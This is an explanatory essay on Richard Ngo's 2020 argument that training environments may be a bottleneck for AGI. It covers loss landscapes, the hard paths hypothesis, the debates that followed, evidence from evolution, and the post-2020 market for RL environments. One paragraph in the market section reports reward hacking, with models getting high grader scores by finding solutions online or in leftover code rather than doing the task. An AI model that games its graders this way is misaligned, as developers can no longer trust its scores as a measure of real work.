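# Richard Ngo's argument that training environments may be a bottleneck for AGI

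## What Ngo claimed about environments and AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training. Many forecasts of when researchers will build one are based on computing power and algorithms. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Richard Ngo (2020) argued that the training environment, meaning the data, tasks and feedback from which a model learns, also matters more than it first seems. Few environments may lead a learning system to develop general intelligence rather than skill at one narrow thing. If so, those forecasts could put the arrival of AGI too early.

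Ngo posted the argument on LessWrong on 17 July 2020. OpenAI had announced its language model GPT-3 that May. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what the model's success implied, called it the largest neural network ever trained, by over an order of magnitude. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Ngo in 2022, he was a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team before he began a PhD on the analogy between AI development and human evolution.

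"Environment" is used broadly here to include video games, simulated rooms for robots, and the text that a language model learns to predict. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, Ngo agreed that a narrow intelligence does one specific task and a general one does many, and he said that one common way to think about generality is as the ability to deal with a wide range of environments. The question is then whether training in the environments people can build produces competence in the far larger number they can't build.

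### Loss landscapes and the two questions

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together determine how it behaves. Each setting of the parameters has a loss, which is the network's error on the training task. A loss landscape represents the loss as a height above each possible setting, so it is low wherever the network does the task well.

Nobody can compute the loss for every possible setting of a large network's parameters, so training starts from one setting, usually random, and repeatedly makes the small change that would reduce the loss fastest. This method is called gradient descent. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slope from a small sample of the data at each step. Because each step depends only on the slope at the current setting, training can end in a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at all nearby settings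 but higher than at some setting further away. *Learning for Humans, Learning for Machines* gives the example of a small girl who learned to count aloud from one to five as a string of sounds, with no concept of number. Her answers were right, but what she had learned would not let her work out that six came next.

Ngo supposed a type of model for which some parameter settings would amount to an AGI, and asked two questions about any environment in which such a model might train. The first was how much the AGI settings outperform all the others, which corresponds to how low they lie in the loss landscape. The second was how straightforward the path to them is, which depends on whether the local slopes usually point in the right direction and how deep the local minima along the way are.

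The *easy paths hypothesis* is the view that in many environments AGI clearly beats narrower systems and ordinary training leads to it. The *hard paths hypothesis* is the view that environments which straightforwardly reward the development of general intelligence are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks. Ngo treated these as the ends of a spectrum. Both concern how common suitable environments are, so someone who believes in hard paths can grant that a few exist. Researchers would have trouble finding them, because the environments would need particular features that stop a model from settling into specialised skills.

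Ngo mentioned three candidates for such features: groups of agents that pose one another ever harder challenges, realistic simulations, and specific types of human feedback. DeepMind bet heavily on the first two while he worked there. He later recalled on the podcast Manifold that its leaders believed intelligence required "grounded, embodied data", and that the lab did strikingly little work on language.

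The two questions can have opposite answers, as a toy case shows. Imagine a model with a single parameter, *w*, that is learning to add whole numbers, and let its loss be

L(*w*) = 3*w*⁴ − 28*w*³ + 84*w*² − 96*w* + 72.

The slope of this curve is 12(*w* − 1)(*w* − 2)(*w* − 4).

| *w* | Loss | Slope | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | −96 | guesses |
| 1 | 35 | 0 | recalls a memorised table of common sums |
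| 2 | 40 | 0 | mixes the table with a half-formed procedure |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | follows a procedure that adds any numbers |

The general procedure is by far the best solution, even on the training task itself. Training starts at *w* = 0, where the slope is steeply downhill to the right, so gradient descent increases *w* in small steps until it reaches 1, where the ground is flat and it stops. To get from the table to the procedure, it would have to climb over the ridge at 2, which gradient descent does not do. If it had started at *w* = 2.5, it would have gone straight down to 4.

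In a summary that Ngo endorsed, Rohin Shah, who writes the AI safety digest Alignment Newsletter, made the general point that the hard paths hypothesis can be true even if an AGI would be the optimal solution in most environments. A single parameter exaggerates the trap, because a real network can move in billions of directions, and if a ridge blocks one of them, there may be a way around it along another. But Shah's version doesn't need a ridge. It requires only that no path to AGI is steeper than the paths to other places, because gradient descent takes the steepest way down.

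### Optimisers and the bitter lesson

All of this depends on the optimiser, which Ngo assumed would be fairly similar to the stochastic gradient descent of 2020. A perfect optimiser would always find the lowest point, so the hills would not matter and only the first of his questions would remain.

Ngo's other assumption was that future models would have no very strong inductive biases. An inductive bias is what a model's design inclines it to learn before it sees any data. He expected these models to be powerful all-purpose learners, and what they learned to depend mainly on the environment. He based this on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards the attempts at a task that score well. The essay argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own understanding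 of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back. General methods that could use more computation, above all search and learning, overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that developers should build in only the methods that can discover such contents.

Sutton's argument supports Ngo's assumption but doesn't quite establish it. Sutton was advising researchers on what to leave out of their programs, and he didn't discuss which environments would lead the programs to learn it instead. The methods he favors also retain some built-in assumptions. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and certain kinds of invariance. Ngo needs only the weaker premise that nobody will manage to build in general reasoning by hand.

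### Why a low loss does not ensure generality

Ngo thought it would be difficult to make such learners general because the training loss always measures performance on a specific task. Developers have no principled way to reward a model for doing that task in a way that would carry over to a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Neural networks are very good at doing exactly what the feedback rewards, and large ones can fit even random feedback by memorising it.

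Machine learning already has a similar problem: a model must do well on test examples that it did not see in training. There are standard ways to help it do so, but test examples normally resemble the training examples, whereas an AGI has to cope with tasks that are different in kind from those it trained on. Ngo thought the two problems were similar in theory, but that the second was much broader in practice.

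One remedy is to vary the training tasks, but Ngo doubted that this could go far enough, since no set of tasks will come anywhere near the full diversity of what people want AGIs to do. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, Jiang (2023) argues that random variation over a large space of simulated environments is not enough, because as the space grows, a random draw can become less likely to produce an environment from which the agent learns anything useful. Jiang's partial solution is to generate environments automatically at the edge of what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way on mazes or racetracks coped markedly better with new ones of the same kind, but this is narrower generalisation than Ngo had in mind.

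The other remedy is regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, for instance by adding a penalty for large parameter values. Ngo expected it to be very helpful overall, but doubted that anyone knew how far it could turn a hard-path environment into an easy-path one. The adding model shows why this is a fair worry. Adding a penalty of 8 to its loss for each unit by which *w* falls short of 4 removes the hollow at the memorised table, so the loss falls all the way as *w* goes from 0 to 4. But choosing that penalty requires knowing where the general solution is. A penalty on large parameter values can be chosen without knowing this, and here it would push *w* the wrong way. Regularisation may prevent overfitting, but Ngo considered it an open question how that relates to the kind of generalisation that lets people do mathematics, which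 they did not evolve to do.

### The dispute over architecture

In the comments under *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Steven Byrnes challenged the assumption about inductive bias. Byrnes is a physicist by training who describes his work as AGI safety research with a focus on the brain's algorithms. He wrote that GPT-3 was "held back by having the wrong architecture, not the wrong environment". An architecture is the layout of a network's computations, and GPT-3's is the Transformer. Transformers learn more from the same data than older designs do, so a future design might learn still more and come closer to AGI after training on the same text.

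Ngo replied that the content of what a model learns comes from its environment. He said nobody had used knowledge of language to build, for example, a separate Transformer for each part of speech. He argued that as models grew more powerful and general, whether a model with the *capacity* to become an AGI became one would depend to a significant extent on its environment.

Byrnes was still puzzled, so he wrote a caricature of each side. In the caricature of his own view, Transformers trained by gradient descent can't reason, but a better architecture and learning algorithm, trained on the same text-prediction task, will produce an AGI. In the caricature of Ngo's view, reasoning is a property of the trained model rather than of the design. If training on text prediction hasn't produced reasoning, that is evidence that the task doesn't require it, and a new design trained on the same task probably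 wouldn't learn it either. Ngo accepted this as a caricature of his view. He did not believe researchers would come up with an architecture biased towards reasoning, but he found it "totally plausible" that future architectures might be able to reason in ways Transformers couldn't, just because they were more powerful in general. Byrnes said he more or less meant an architecture biased towards reasoning.

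Shah's view was between theirs, but closer to Ngo's. He broadly endorsed the view that Byrnes had attributed to Ngo, but did not accept that Transformers trained on text can't reason, because further scaling might show that they can. He also thought text prediction might be enough with slightly better architectures and learning algorithms, but he doubted it, except in the "degenerate sense" that designers could put so much information into the architecture that they had more or less built the AGI themselves. In a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he expected many human-like skills to emerge from very large networks trained on diverse data with an enormous amount of computation. He suggested that an architecture inclined towards causality, or towards building ideas out of parts, might reduce the computation needed, which is a different role for architecture from the one Byrnes had in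 mind.

Byrnes made his case at more length in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, with "very low confidence". Since 2023 it has carried a notice telling readers not to assume that he still agrees with it. One of its arguments weakens the appeal to Sutton. Sutton says that the best solution to a problem will be a general method that exploits computation, not that *any* such method will solve every problem given enough computation. A plain fully connected network, for example, will not do what a Transformer does, however large it grows. So the bitter lesson leaves open whether today's general method is the right one. Byrnes also argued that a Transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long it can deliberate, whereas a person can think for longer.

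The second argument has held up less well. Reasoning models now avoid the cap by writing out long chains of intermediate text and reading them back, and developers obtained much of that ability by changing the training tasks and feedback while keeping the Transformer. On this point Ngo's position looks stronger. Byrnes still holds the wider claim. In a discussion of his 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he proposed training a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because real understanding has to enter its parameters and it would understand written notes no better than the textbooks. One commenter answered that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that it could use later. Byrnes noted that nobody has run the experiment.

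### A precedent, and the scope of the claim

Before Ngo, Clune (2019) had singled out environments in *AI-GAs*, which proposed algorithms that would produce general AI by learning nearly everything researchers now design by hand: the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environments. Clune considered environments the least studied and hardest of the three, and he too worried about local optima. He argued that scoring agents on general intelligence would mislead the search for it, much as IQ tests would be useless for breeding intelligence from bacteria. He preferred a process that keeps inventing new challenges along with agents that can meet them, and hoped that general intelligence would eventually appear among the solutions. Clune considered this a promising research programme, while Ngo focused on the delay that environments might cause.

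Ngo was mainly concerned that environments would become a bottleneck in the coming decades. One commenter objected that they plainly weren't one in 2020, since nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good Go simulator, and collecting the text was not the hard part of reproducing GPT-3. Ngo largely conceded this, calling the claim that environments were *already* a bottleneck "much weaker". He did think that a better dataset might bring existing methods significantly closer to AGI, and suggested carefully marking which passages in the text used for GPT-3 contained good reasoning. For the longer run, he proposed asking whether anyone with 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. If not, he argued, environments would become a bottleneck unless somebody worked on them within the decade. He was "very uncertain"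 how likely different types of environment were to contain easy paths, and considered the hard paths hypothesis no more than plausible.

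## Evidence from game-playing AI, GPT-3 and human evolution

Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously mainly because of the history of AI. Researchers had repeatedly built machines to do tasks that seemed to demand general intelligence, such as chess, Go and StarCraft, and found that the machines could do little else. Ngo connected this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard, such as playing chess, are often easier to automate than things a small child does without thinking, such as walking across a room. He thought that anyone who believes they have found tasks that strongly reward general intelligence should ask how their position differs from that of earlier researchers, who believed the same about their own tasks.

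He made the point again in September 2021, in a written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to be catastrophic by default. Ngo wrote that the algorithm that solved chess was essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required more flexible learning algorithms, he wrote, but the resulting systems came nowhere near generalising to anything else. He put StarCraft, the team game Dota and protein folding in the same group. He expected the trend to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

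These cases are not equally good evidence about training environments. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, shows that a narrow system can play superb chess, so an AGI would have little advantage there. But engineers wrote most of it by hand, so it isn't evidence of where training on chess leads. The Go and StarCraft systems did learn from games, so they are examples of an environment producing narrow skill. But each trained on only one game, so they are weak evidence about the many-task environments that the hypothesis also covers.

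Yudkowsky raised a different objection, in reply to Ngo's statement that it would be hard to create artificial environments rich enough for training agents on long-term goals. He argued that posing a problem generally takes less effort than solving it, so making environments more challenging would hardly be a bottleneck compared with making AIs smart enough to cope with them. He seems right about difficulty, but Ngo needed environments that reward generality, and a hard task doesn't necessarily do that. Go is very easy to pose and very hard to play well, yet training on it produced a narrow system.

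### Was anyone short of environments?

The commenter who pointed out that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator gave several more examples. Researchers were testing agents on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Some of these, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, were notoriously difficult, and adding more games would not have helped. Procgen, a benchmark that generates new game levels automatically, had plenty of variation, yet agents still performed weakly on it. OpenAI's Universe, a large collection of games and other computer tasks, had failed for reasons other than a shortage of tasks. The commenter granted that a new dataset sometimes unlocks progress, as the labelled photographs of ImageNet did, but said that when researchers exhaust one dataset, there are usually others they haven't solved.

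Ngo did not think this was very useful evidence. An agent could master every Atari game and be no closer to AGI, so we can learn little about what would get researchers to AGI from what held them back on Atari. He wanted to know how much faster progress would be with environments better suited to developing general intelligence. The field was running out of headline challenges like Go and StarCraft, which he took as a hint that better environments would help. So his test was to ask what researchers would train on if they had 10,000 times the computing power.

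This answers the objection as stated, since the commenter gave no reason to think that solving the existing benchmarks would produce AGI. But the test doesn't show that environments *would* become a bottleneck. Nobody could observe its result in 2020, and it doesn't separate how rare suitable environments are from whether researchers could identify one in advance. With 10,000 times the computing power of 2020, researchers might not need to identify one in advance, because they could try a hundred candidates with a hundred times the 2020 computing power each. That plan fails if suitable environments are much rarer than one in a hundred or take too long to build, but whether they are that rare was the point in dispute.

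More text was an obvious candidate answer to Ngo's question. How good an answer it was depended on one's view of GPT-3.

### Two readings of GPT-3

Ngo compared GPT-3 with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The two game-playing programs played well without being able to reason, and GPT-3 did well on language, arguably also without that ability. He thought each case suggested that optimising for the task was not enough to create general intelligence. By 2020 it seemed unreasonable to expect a superhuman chess program to be generally intelligent by default, but he thought people used to believe something close to this.

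Ngo called GPT-3 "significantly weaker" evidence than the game-playing AIs, but didn't give a reason. One plausible reason is that Deep Blue and AlphaGo had reached the top level in chess and Go without general intelligence, which suggests that playing those games well doesn't require it. GPT-3 was still far from the best possible predictor of text, and a better predictor might have to reason.

Shah drew nearly the opposite lesson from GPT-3. The plausibility of hard paths had been one of his main reasons for expecting AGI later than others working on deep learning. But GPT-3 showed "quite a lot of generality", so he had begun to think it more likely that designing the environment would not be too hard. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

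Ngo's two statements are compatible if generality comes in degrees. GPT-3 gained some ability at translation, arithmetic and verse by predicting text, though its developers did not set out to teach it these as separate skills. AlphaGo gained nothing comparable from Go. GPT-3's range of skills is evidence for easy paths, while its apparent weakness at reasoning is evidence for hard ones. The range seems to be the stronger evidence, because most earlier systems were narrow, and they also reasoned poorly.

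By the time of the 2021 exchange, Ngo had moved further, describing a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a model has to start understanding them at a high level of abstraction, and that if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually develops a model of that world. He admitted that he was saying this with hindsight, and that before the GPT models he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view of them as shallow memorisers. This is a considerable retreat from the picture of a learner stuck with specialised skills, because on a continuous spectrum memorising patterns is a step towards general intelligence.

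### How much luck was there in human evolution?

Ngo suspected that many people dismiss the hard paths hypothesis because humans became generally intelligent in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose. He replied that any being who can ask how likely this was must come from an environment that could produce general intelligence, so our existence can't show how lucky we were.

The human case might still support easy paths if a careful study of our ancestors' environment turned up nothing special, but Ngo thought it would turn up plenty. He listed large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordination in hunting, sexual selection, a long childhood, teaching, the benefits of catching those who break norms, dexterous fingers, a capable voice and sharp senses, and he expected there to be more that nobody has identified. If humans became generally intelligent only because all of these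 came together just right, it will be tricky to design an environment that does the same. But the list isn't evidence that humans needed all of them, since every species has a long list of peculiarities and Ngo claimed only that these arguably helped.

He also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species has as many neurons as a human, but its brain magically stays the same size and weight and needs no energy. Its body stays as it is now, only its brain evolves, and humans keep away. Nearly any species would develop further narrow abilities useful where it lived. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it within a hundred million years or so. Ngo expected that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws, perhaps because they were too solitary for language to be very useful, because they could not handle complex tools,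 or because they would soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence would not help.

One commenter took this to mean that elephants did not evolve human-level intelligence despite having huge brains, long social lives and the ability to manipulate objects. Ngo clarified that he was claiming they *wouldn't* evolve it. The fact that they *didn't* provides little information, because if they had, they would be the ones asking why primates had not. He added that the elephants' environment is not a random sample either, since it is correlated with ours.

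Real elephants have more neurons than humans, but fewer in the cerebral cortex, on which planning and reasoning depend heavily. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, which has a large role in coordinating movement. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

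Whales are probably not a better test, because they seem to have far fewer cortical neurons than humans. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reported that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons as a human in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. That would come close to Ngo's experiment, because the pilot whale is a social animal with flippers and no technology. However, *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) used another method and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a species previously estimated to have 12.8 billion. Humans have about 16 billion. The study examined half the brain of a single whale, but its result fits the pattern across several dozen other mammals, which predicts only about 3 billion for the pilot whale. So probably no living animal's failure to develop science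 can show what a human number of cortical neurons does in another environment.

Byrnes pointed out an important difference between evolution and AI training. An AI trained on human text skips some chicken-and-egg problems that evolution faced, because the language already exists. Speakers gain nothing from putting rich ideas into sounds until there are listeners who can extract them, and listeners gain nothing from that ability until there are such speakers. Similarly, the abilities needed to create a technological society may bring little advantage until such a society exists. Byrnes suspected that problems like these were why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve.

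Ngo agreed and edited his post, but he still thought other features would be harder to supply. If animals need flexible limbs to benefit from general tool use, an AI might need a simulation with equally flexible interactions, and even the best video games were far from that. To learn scientific reasoning, rather than repeat existing science, an AI might need thousands or millions of example theories.

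Ngo's own 2021 account of human evolution strengthens Byrnes's point. He attributed the difference between humans and chimpanzees to bigger brains, a range of small adaptations that help humans learn from one another, and a rich culture to grow up in. He doubted that the brain's underlying algorithms had changed much, because the two species have such similar brains and diverged so recently. He also noted that AIs would train in a cultural environment from the beginning. If he was right, a language model can get much of what chimpanzees lacked from data, and fewer items on his 2020 list have to be built into a training environment.

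### What our own existence can show

Ngo's claim that we can't infer much from our own existence is about an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only places that produce observers are ever observed from within. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already analysed this effect on arguments that use evolution to draw conclusions about AI. They found that the effect's implications depend on how one should reason from the fact that one exists, which is an unsettled question in philosophy.

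One approach is the *self-sampling assumption*, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the group of possible observers among whom you count yourself, such as all evolved intelligent beings. A rival approach adds the *self-indication assumption*, that your existence is a reason, other things being equal, to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

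Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets, and that before considering your own existence you think two hypotheses are equally likely. Intelligence arises on 1 planet in 2 under the "easy" hypothesis and on 1 in 1,000,000 under the "hard" one. Every planet where it arises has the same number of observers, with experiences like yours.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with observers | 500 billion | 1 million |
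| Share of observers who find that intelligence arose on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Odds under self-sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under self-indication | 500,000 | 1 |

Under self-sampling, you compare the share of observers who see what you see on each hypothesis. That share is the same on both, so you learn practically nothing and stay at even odds. Under self-indication, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in your position, which makes "easy" 500,000 times as likely as "hard". If other evidence had favoured "hard" by a thousand to one, "easy" would still be ahead by 500 to 1.

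Self-sampling gives this result only if there are many planets. If there were only ten, there would almost certainly be no observers anywhere under "hard", so the existence of observers would be strong evidence for "easy" even under self-sampling.

Ngo did not say which anthropic assumption he was using, but his reasoning fits the self-sampling assumption. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is very strong evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, but it isn't evidence that intelligence evolves as easily as we can imagine. Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer observers would find, as we do, that it took about 4.5 billion years.

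The self-indication assumption implies that anyone who gives even the slightest initial probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every rival has even stranger consequences, while *Antropocentric Bias* rejects this whole style of reasoning as incoherent. Ngo's reply to the human example is therefore sound on one respectable view and badly wrong on another.

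Even if intelligence evolves easily, an environment that produces it may be hard for people to build. Evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal brain activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. They expected that engineers could reduce this requirement by many orders of magnitude, but could not estimate how many. They also thought that an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would plausibly be more efficient than one that copied nature closely. Ngo could accept all this, since his worry was that nobody yet knew how to design such an environment.

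### Evidence from other animals

Selection effects do not distort everything in the evolutionary record. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* We would find intelligence on Earth however hard it was to evolve, but we would not expect to find sonar here if it were extremely hard to evolve. If we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% of planets with observers and that it exists on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first, even under the self-sampling assumption.

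The same reasoning applies to intelligence that evolved outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nonetheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are a third example. Our existence did not depend on any of these animals becoming intelligent, so Shulman and Bostrom take them as evidence that it is not exceedingly hard for fairly complex minds to evolve from simple nervous systems.

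*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes these cases as unbiased evidence. That is a little too strong, because all of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been extremely lucky. Ngo made a similar point about his thought experiment. Sexual selection may be essential, or the small storage capacity of DNA may keep animals from settling into narrow skills. Other species share both features with us, but a training environment would lack them by default.

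A crow's kind of intelligence may also not be extendable. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which beats people at chess with methods that can't easily be adapted to anything else. If crow and octopus brains are similarly limited, we can learn little about general intelligence from their evolution. No second species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve than it looks, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so. Humans have already driven many species extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

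The timing of evolution may be evidence of how difficult this last stretch was. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period because our evolution needed "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the whole period. On planets where all the steps happen anyway, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the time available. Shulman and Bostrom infer from this model that there was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That makes a long series of improbable breakthroughs unlikely, but one would be enough to make general intelligence rare.

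The hard-steps model is disputed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps and that humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become habitable for complex life. They present this as a testable alternative, not a refutation. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends Carter's model, partly on the grounds that it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no other civilisations. If Mills and colleagues are right, human origins were less of a fluke than Carter thought. It would still be unclear how many of the environments people can build would take a learner from the level of a crow to that of a scientist, a transition evolution on Earth has made only once.

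## Training experiments and laboratory practice since 2020

Researchers can test how much the environment matters by retraining a model in a different one, which they can't do with human evolution. In the cleanest test, they keep the learning method fixed, change what the model trains on, and measure how well it does on tasks that weren't in its training.

### Experiments that change the environment

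In 2021, DeepMind trained agents to play games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Software generated the terrain and the rules, and picked new games to suit each agent as it improved. After training on about 700,000 different games, the agents could make some progress at nearly all the games DeepMind had held back from training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. XLand was close to the kind of environment Ngo had hoped for, with several agents in an ever-changing simulation, and it produced broader skill than Go or StarCraft had. But these test games took place in the same kind of world, with the same body, and today's most general systems were developed from language models.

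In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models. They built 400 small environments by hand that generate reasoning problems and check the answers automatically. Models that trained in more of these environments did better in ones they had not trained in. Training in all 400 raised a small model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. The environments also adjusted the difficulty of their problems to the model, which may explain part of the gap. Still, variety seems to have helped more than extra computation, as Ngo would expect, though the test covered only problems that a short program can check.

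Both studies used reinforcement learning (RL). Before RL, language models go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. In 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment on how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took one public dataset and one published model recipe (a network design with its training settings). The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was far larger and far more carefully filtered. The experimenters trained small models from scratch using combinations of recipe and dataset, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

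With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experimenters concluded that the two gains were mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains would multiply to about 44, while changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. This suggests that, at least on these tests, an improvement in one leaves less for the other to contribute.

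The ratio may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity, so their training data matters more. The experimenters also think newer designs may be valuable mainly because they make huge training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment of this size can't detect. The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, a later dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and program code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because much of it is little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary web prose.

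A more basic limitation for Ngo's argument is that the experiment is good evidence that data affects how fast models learn, but not evidence about whether any dataset leads to general intelligence. A developer could match a twelvefold gain in efficiency by using twelve times as much computation, but in a hard-path environment more computation would not help, because training would keep leading to narrow skills.

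### The market for training tasks

Since OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, laboratories have bought or built a growing range of RL environments. They use the term for a setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, along with tasks and a grader that scores the model's attempts. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for a study that the research group Epoch AI published in January 2026. Barber and Denain called the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck" for scaling capabilities. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product like Slack could cost $300,000.

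A useful task has to be hard but possible. In a common form of RL, the model makes many attempts at the same task and learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. At 0.1% it is only 6%, so the model would usually learn nothing from the task. In terms of Ngo's loss landscape, there would be no slope to follow. Developers therefore supply tasks of graded difficulty, because what a model learns from the easier ones can help it solve the harder ones.

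The interviewees' most consistent concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from a grader without doing the task the grader was meant to measure. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug might search for the solution online, or find it in a later version of the code that the builders forgot to remove. A carelessly designed grader is harmful because it teaches the model to cheat. One founder said guarding against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

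Many of these interviewees sell environments, so they benefit if laboratories believe that good ones are scarce. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu have the same interest, since they work at Mechanize, another supplier. Their *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) argued that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because cheap tasks would waste expensive computation. In its example, a model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens in each. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if the laboratory uses the task five times. The paper used $15 because customers paid that much for output from the model Grok 4, and it reasoned that the same chips could have been earning that amount. A laboratory with spare chips would give up less. The 500,000 tokens was a forecast, five times what Mechanize was then seeing.

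Prices for the best tasks seem to have risen. In January, Barber and Denain heard that $20,000 for a single task was rare. Later in the year, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis said that high-quality software engineering tasks cost five figures each, and that the big laboratories' data budgets for 2026 would exceed $10 billion (许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*). Mercor, which supplies training data made by experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). These data budgets and Mercor's revenue cover much more than RL environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* put the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending with American data firms at about $500 million a year, also without a separate estimate for environments.

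Computing power still costs far more than RL environments. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. But an input that takes up a small share of the budget can still hold up progress if extra money doesn't quickly buy more of it. Interviewees said that experts weren't that hard to find, but that it was difficult to manage them and keep quality high as the number of tasks grew.

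The laboratories of 2026 have plenty of ideas about what to train on, from fixing software to filing expense reports, but too few well-made tasks. This is not quite the bottleneck Ngo had in mind, since he doubted that researchers would know what to train on even with 10,000 times the computing power. Still, the demand for so many different environments is some evidence for hard paths. If practice in a few fields made a model competent at everything, laboratories would have less reason to pay for a replica of Slack. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. The demand for variety may instead arise because customers want near-perfect reliability with particular products, and even a quick general learner gets more reliable with practice.

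In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, described an outcome much like the one Ngo worries about. AI would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but "the true spark of generalization" would never come, and a gap between training and the real world would persist. Millidge thought this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

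### What counts as algorithmic progress

Forecasters commonly divide the causes of AI progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress". This seems to leave out environments, as Ngo complained, but in many estimates algorithmic progress includes better data.

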